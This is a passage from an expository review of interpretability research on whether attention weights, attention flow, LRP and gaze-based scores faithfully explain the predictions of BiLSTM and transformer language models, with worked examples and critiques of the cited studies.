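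On the other corpus, which covers expressed opinions, crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 35 per cent of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18 per cent. The rest were ties. The trained attention was more plausible, but finding the most influential word still took 17 checks. The words ranked above it held .69 of the total attention, more than the .5 expected from a random ranking. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the rationales were too long. The rationales averaged more than four words, compared with fewer than two in the first corpus, and included fillers such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

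This matters for Eberle and colleagues' proposal to train transformers so that their attention flow correlates with gaze. Gaze spreads over even more words than the long rationales do. Such training might well make attention more plausible, but someone would still have to test whether it also made attention faithful.

### Webcams in place of annotators

Rationales are expensive to collect, so a cheap substitute would be useful even if it measured only plausibility. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) tested whether gaze recorded by ordinary webcams could replace them. Their 126 English, 51 Spanish and 19 German participants saw a question and looked for the answer in a text averaging 80 to 97 words. The rationale was the answer itself, usually two or three words, which other people had marked.

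The team fine-tuned four multilingual models related to BERT to find the answers. They then scored the words with five methods: attention in the first layer, attention in the last layer, attention rollout (which multiplies the weights through the layers), a gradient method, and a version of LRP adapted to transformers. For each model and language, they ranked the methods by agreement with the rationales and again by agreement with gaze. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 cases, with coefficients from .52 to .97.

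With only five ranks, a correlation must be at least .9 to be significant, so the calculation probably counts the three training runs of each model separately, and these are not independent evidence. Where the rankings disagreed, first-layer attention tended to rank higher by gaze, which fits its close match with reading times in other studies. A developer who chose an explanation method by gaze would therefore be biased towards one that reflects simple properties of words, such as frequency.

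Brandl and colleagues also measured how well each score picks out the answer. They used a measure that equals the chance that a word from the answer scores higher than a word from the rest of the text, so guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Word score | Answer word ranked above another word |
|---|---|
| LRP | about 67–96% |
| Gaze | 59–73% |
| Attention (first layer, last layer, rollout) | mostly below 65% |

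LRP points to the answer more reliably than gaze does. The task design may have contributed to this. These models answer by selecting the first and last words of a span of text, and LRP traces the score of that selection back to the input, so much of the relevance may land on the selected words. Brandl and colleagues also excluded cases where a model answered poorly, which removed many cases where its relevance would have pointed elsewhere.

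More accurate recordings would probably make gaze a better benchmark. In a smaller English study with 19 unpaid volunteers, whose recordings were more accurate, the median was higher, at between 77 and 81 per cent. Glasses were a major source of error. Among ten people using the same laptop in the same room, the webcam's average accuracy was 54 per cent for those without glasses and 20 per cent for those with them.

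The way people read also makes gaze harder to interpret. Gaze was worse at identifying answers near the end of a text, perhaps because people stop reading once they find what they need, and by the time they reach a late answer they have looked at many other words. People who spent longer on a text were also more likely to answer wrongly, so a long reading time can reflect difficulty as well as importance. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze cannot yet fully replace good rationales but is useful when such rationales are unavailable.

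### Removing the heads that attend where people look

People who use attention as an explanation usually also assume that the heads that put high weight on a word are the ones that use it. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026) by removing heads from 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama and Qwen models.

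The task was to complete a pattern. People saw seven icons in an arrangement such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B, from four options while an eye tracker and an EEG recorded them. The models received three solved examples, then a text version of the pattern with words in place of the icons. This task differs greatly from reading a film review, and the people and the models did not see the same material. But the correct answer depends on a few identifiable items, and the models are much larger and newer than BERT.

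Many heads attended mainly to the item that appears only once, like the B in AAABAAA. Pinier and colleagues call them novelty heads. In every model, the attention of the clearest novelty heads correlated positively with how long people looked at each position, with an average correlation of .37. This was after subtracting the average for each position across all the patterns. Without that step, the correlation was −.05. So novelty heads resemble people in how they respond to a change of pattern, but not in which positions they generally favour.

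The team then set the heads' outputs to zero, starting with the clearest novelty heads, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of heads at random. When 30 per cent of the heads were removed in this order, the models were on average 14 percentage points more accurate than after random removal. Removing 800 of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads this way lowered its accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while random removal lowered it to below 50 per cent.

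Other heads mattered far more. Pinier and colleagues identified them by scrambling the pattern in the prompt and estimating how much each head's normal output would restore the right answer. Removing the top 12.5 per cent of heads by this measure lowered performance by 43 points more than removing heads at random.

The result is consistent with the models using the items people look at. In five of the eight patterns, the item that appears once is also the correct answer, and the match between novelty heads and gaze comes mostly from these five. To answer correctly, a model has to use that item somehow, and the heads with the largest effect on the answer also attended to it. Attention to the right item is therefore a poor indication of whether a head contributes to the answer.

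Removing novelty heads can still hurt accuracy, depending on where they are. In a separate test, the team removed 130 of them from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B, and accuracy fell by 15 points. Removing 130 heads that attend to repeated items, from similar layers, lowered it by 5.5 points. The main comparison used equal numbers of random and novelty heads but didn't match their layers, so location may explain some of the difference there. Other heads may also take over when a novelty head is removed, so a small loss of accuracy could understate what the head normally does.

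## Whether attention weights count as an explanation

Models often lose little accuracy when the heads that attend where people look are removed. This result is relevant to a dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

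Most of their networks were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per position. A single attention step then averages these vectors, and the prediction depends only on the average.

For the first test, they compared the weights with gradients, and with how much the output changed when they deleted each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of .4 means about 70 per cent of pairs are in the same order. They also repeated the gradient comparison with a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention step.

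| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, deletion | Separate words, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | .38–.40 | .33–.34 | .69 |
| Long film reviews | .37 | .30–.31 | .65–.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | .08–.13 | .05–.14 | .65–.66 |
| Diabetes in patient records | .38–.47 | .38–.44 | .68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | .20 | .16 | .48 |

The last column suggests the cause. In a BiLSTM, the vector at one position also contains information from the words around it, so a weight on that position applies to several words at once. When each vector represents a single word, attention agrees with gradients much better. A transformer's later layers have the same problem.

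Jain and Wallace point out that gradients and deletion are not the ground truth about a model either. But in nearly all the tasks, these two measures agreed with each other more than with attention.

For the second test, they kept the position vectors and changed only the weights. In one version they shuffled the weights 100 times. In another they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most .01, or .05 for question answering. Shuffling often changed the output very little, even when one word had held most of the attention, and the search often found almost completely different weights. The network gave one negative film review a .01 probability of being positive when it attended to "waste", and the probability stayed at .01 when the weight moved to words such as "was". The main exception was patients whose records did indicate diabetes.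 A few words determine that prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

The arithmetic shows how this can happen. In a classifier with two classes,

probability of "positive" = σ(Σₜ αₜ × sₜ)

where αₜ is the weight on position t, sₜ is the score that the network would give that position's vector alone, and σ turns a score into a probability. Suppose "waste" and "was" both have a score of −4.6, because the vector for "was" has absorbed information from its neighbours. Any division of the attention between them gives σ(−4.6) = .01. Even if "was" had a score of −6, moving all the weight to it would lower the probability only to .002, which is within the permitted change. The search is therefore easiest when the network is already confident.

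Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights for each text and inserted them into a trained network. But a network normally computes these weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, and might never produce the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They found such networks, but the substitute weights did poorly when used to guide a simpler model. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by the word. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit them with separating plausible explanations from faithful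 ones.

The alternative weights rule out one common claim, that the network called the review negative because it attended to "waste" and would otherwise have decided differently. They don't show that the learned weights are uninformative. The prediction could even depend on "waste" under both sets of weights, if the vector for "was" carries information about "waste".

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero and checked whether the decision changed. Removing highly weighted items often made little difference, and gradients predicted the effect of a removal better than the weights did. Larger weights still tended to have larger effects, so attention was a noisy guide to importance.

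### Whether a poor match with gaze counts against attention

Eberle and colleagues call the interpretation of self-attention an open problem and cite both sides of the 2019 exchange. They present their results as further evidence that raw attention weights do not reliably show which words are relevant. Even when they picked the last-layer head that best matched gaze for each sentence, it generally matched gaze less well than attention flow did.

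This inference also assumes that the words people look at longest are the ones that matter to BERT. Without that assumption, raw attention could match gaze poorly either because it misrepresents BERT or because BERT relies on different words than people do, and a correlation with gaze can't show which.

The study's own results show that the premise is unreliable, because the convolutional network's LRP scores matched gaze poorly but gave one of the best word orders for BERT in input reduction. There is still a good case against using raw attention in deep layers as an explanation, but it comes from experiments that change a model's input or weights.

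Attention flow illustrates the difference. In the gaze study, flow from BERT's first layer correlated with gaze at .63 on the film reviews and .60 in the relation search, almost the same as flow from the last layer. First-layer flow is just that layer's attention adjusted for the residual connection, so tracing the weights through eleven more layers added almost nothing to the match with gaze. On Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, however, flow's correlation with the effect of blanking out words rose from .32 in the first layer to .70 in the last. The models and tasks differ, but a method can become a better account of the model without matching gaze more closely.

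### Attention flow and fair shares

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) gave a theoretical argument for attention flow in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a group's payoff among its players. Each player gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over all possible joining orders.

Suppose "mesmerizing" alone raises a model's confidence by .4, "poetry" alone by .1, and both together by .6. If "mesmerizing" comes first, it adds .4 and "poetry" adds .2. If "poetry" comes first, it adds .1 and "mesmerizing" adds .5. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, .45 for "mesmerizing" and .15 for "poetry", which add up to .6. Averaging over all orders is the only way to divide a payoff that always distributes all of it, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, gives equal shares to players who contribute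 equally, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares from both.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flows are Shapley values if the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through them. They calculate the flow once, for the whole network, so blocking one token removes its flow and leaves the others' unchanged. Each token therefore adds its own flow to the payoff, regardless of the order in which tokens are added, and that flow is its Shapley value.

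The proof guarantees less than it seems to, because any scores are Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores, and holding the flows fixed amounts to defining it that way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that raw attention weights are not Shapley values, but in that case they let the remaining words take over the attention of a word that is removed. They do not similarly let the flow find new routes. They also acknowledge that the payoff does not measure whether the model's prediction is correct. A fair division of the flow does little to explain the prediction unless the flow itself reflects how the model makes it.

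Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found a different fault. They send flow from all the output positions to all the input words at once. The maximum total is then fixed, but it can often be divided among the words in more than one way. Suppose at most .6 can flow into a middle node, which has a pipe of capacity .5 to each of two words. The total is .6 whether word 1 gets .5 and word 2 gets .1, or the reverse, or each gets .3. Shapley values must be unique, so these shares aren't Shapley values. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the network in two equivalent ways, one with the direction of the pipes reversed, the solver returned the same total but different word scores for every sentence they tried.

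This objection does not affect the scores in the gaze study. Eberle and colleagues describe their scores as the maximum flow between a pair of nodes, so each word has its own maximum. That maximum has only one value, even if the flow can take several routes to reach it. In the example, it is .5 for word 1 and .5 for word 2.

But the Shapley proof does not cover these pairwise scores either. It applies to the shares of a single joint flow, which add up to the total. Pairwise maxima can add up to more than the total, as they do here (1.0 against .6). The gaze study's scores are well defined, but the proof does not guarantee that they are fair. Neither paper draws this conclusion, which follows from how the two calculations work.

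Azarkhalili and Libbrecht made the division unique by adding a penalty that keeps every pipe away from its limits. They also tried replacing the attention weights with the product of each weight and its gradient, keeping only positive values. To compare the scores, they masked the top-ranked 10 to 90 per cent of the words in each text and averaged the drop in the probability of the model's original answer. Flow based on attention alone did better than raw attention on four of five datasets, by .015 to .051, and worse on the fifth. Including gradients increased the average drop by a further .031 to .185. Gradients may help because they indicate whether information affects the output, while attention weights show only where it could travel.

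### Relevance propagation for transformers

Eberle also helped develop an alternative to attention scores. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ameen Ali, Thomas Schnake, Eberle and colleagues extended LRP to transformers. They started from a common explanation method that multiplies each input by its gradient. In a purely linear network, these products add up to the output, so each product is one input's share of it. Two parts of a transformer prevent the products from adding up this way.

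The attention step multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the words. Gradient times input therefore counts the same contribution twice. If a weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 2, the result is 1.2, but the method assigns 1.2 to the weight and another 1.2 to the value.

The other is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread. Doubling a vector doesn't change the result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling all the inputs by the same factor therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the products of inputs and gradients add up to zero. Even when the words strongly affect the answer, their large positive and negative scores can cancel out.

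Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as fixed numbers while they pass relevance back. In the example, the value then receives 1.2 and the weight receives nothing, which preserves the total. In tests that added or removed words in order of their scores, their method generally did better than plain gradients and attention-based scores, including attention flow. However, a word can also matter by changing where the model attends, and the method leaves out this effect because it holds the weights fixed.

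How well LRP works depends heavily on the choice of rules. In Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's masking test, two earlier ways of applying LRP to transformers did at best slightly better than attention flow on most datasets. LRP's good record on small convolutional networks therefore does not guarantee that every version for transformers will work well.

### Attention scores for generative models

Research on generative models has not settled the dispute. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, report that a score made only from attention weights can rival a method that needs much more computation. Their score, MACS, is high for words that receive strong attention in every layer. For each new word the model produces, MACS takes the highest weight that any head in a layer gives to each input word. It multiplies this weight by .8, adds .2 so that a single low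 value cannot erase the word, and then multiplies the results across the layers.

With two layers, a word with weights of .5 and .5 scores .6 × .6 = .36, while a word with weights of .9 and .1 scores .92 × .28 = .26. The total attention is the same, but the word with steady attention across layers scores higher. Attention rollout, which adds up the products of weights along every path, can instead accumulate many weak signals in a deep network.

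Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions about short passages. They hid up to 20 per cent of the passage, beginning either with the highest-scoring words or with the lowest, and compared how well the model's answers kept their original wording. A larger gap between the two means a more faithful score. They compared it with AttnLRP, a later version of LRP for transformers, and with AtMan, which changes attention to each word in turn and measures the effect:

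| Word score | Gap between hiding low- and high-scoring words | Words or word pieces generated per second |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | .323 | 3.49 |
| MACS | .315 | 5.69 |
| Attention rollout | .082 | 3.04 |
| AtMan | .055 | 1.66 |

The speeds come from a separate summarising task, on which the model produced 7.46 per second with no explanation method running. The .008 gap between AttnLRP and MACS is well within the margin of error. The test changes what the model can read, so it is evidence of faithfulness and not just of agreement with people. It also shows that judging "attention" as a single method is misleading, since MACS and rollout start from the same weights but their results differ greatly.

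However, the task may favour attention. The answer to each question is a phrase in the passage, and a transformer can bring that phrase into its answer only through attention. In almost 98 per cent of cases, MACS picked out the phrase most clearly before the model began to write it. Lan and colleagues' main evaluation covers only one model and this kind of question, and judging the sentiment of a whole review may depend less on fetching one phrase.

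Earlier research had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information forward through a text. If they do so by attracting attention, giving them more of it might help. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this directly in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* by adding a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every head and layer, just before the step that makes the weights add up to 1. They used four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

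At the highest setting, attention to these tokens from five positions away rose by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, and the larger Llama model did worse, though in only two runs. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words at random places. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive.

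The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a change in attention can affect a model without improving it. Even if attention scores were faithful, it would not follow that extra attention to "the" should improve a model. The team checked the shift in attention at only five positions, although many of the cases without a benefit were at distances of 40 to 90. It is also unclear from the paper what improved or worsened. The effects are changes in "degradation", which the paper defines as the percentage by which attention weights fall with distance. If the team measured that here, the test did not show whether the models' predictions followed the shift in attention.

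A further experiment did measure behaviour. The models read four facts about people with invented names, and Dangal and Shakya checked whether they ranked the right name above the other three. They argue that a model's loss of attention over distance does not predict its success. Their figures at 80 tokens suggest otherwise:

| Model | Fall in attention compared with 5 tokens | Right name ranked first |
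|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |

Among the three models, the less a model's attention fell, the better it did. This is not enough to establish a link, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and design, but it is not evidence against one. The changes within each model fit the team's argument better. OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 36 per cent of trials at a distance of 10 tokens and in 84 per cent at 80, although its average attention fell steeply over that range. But changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention either.
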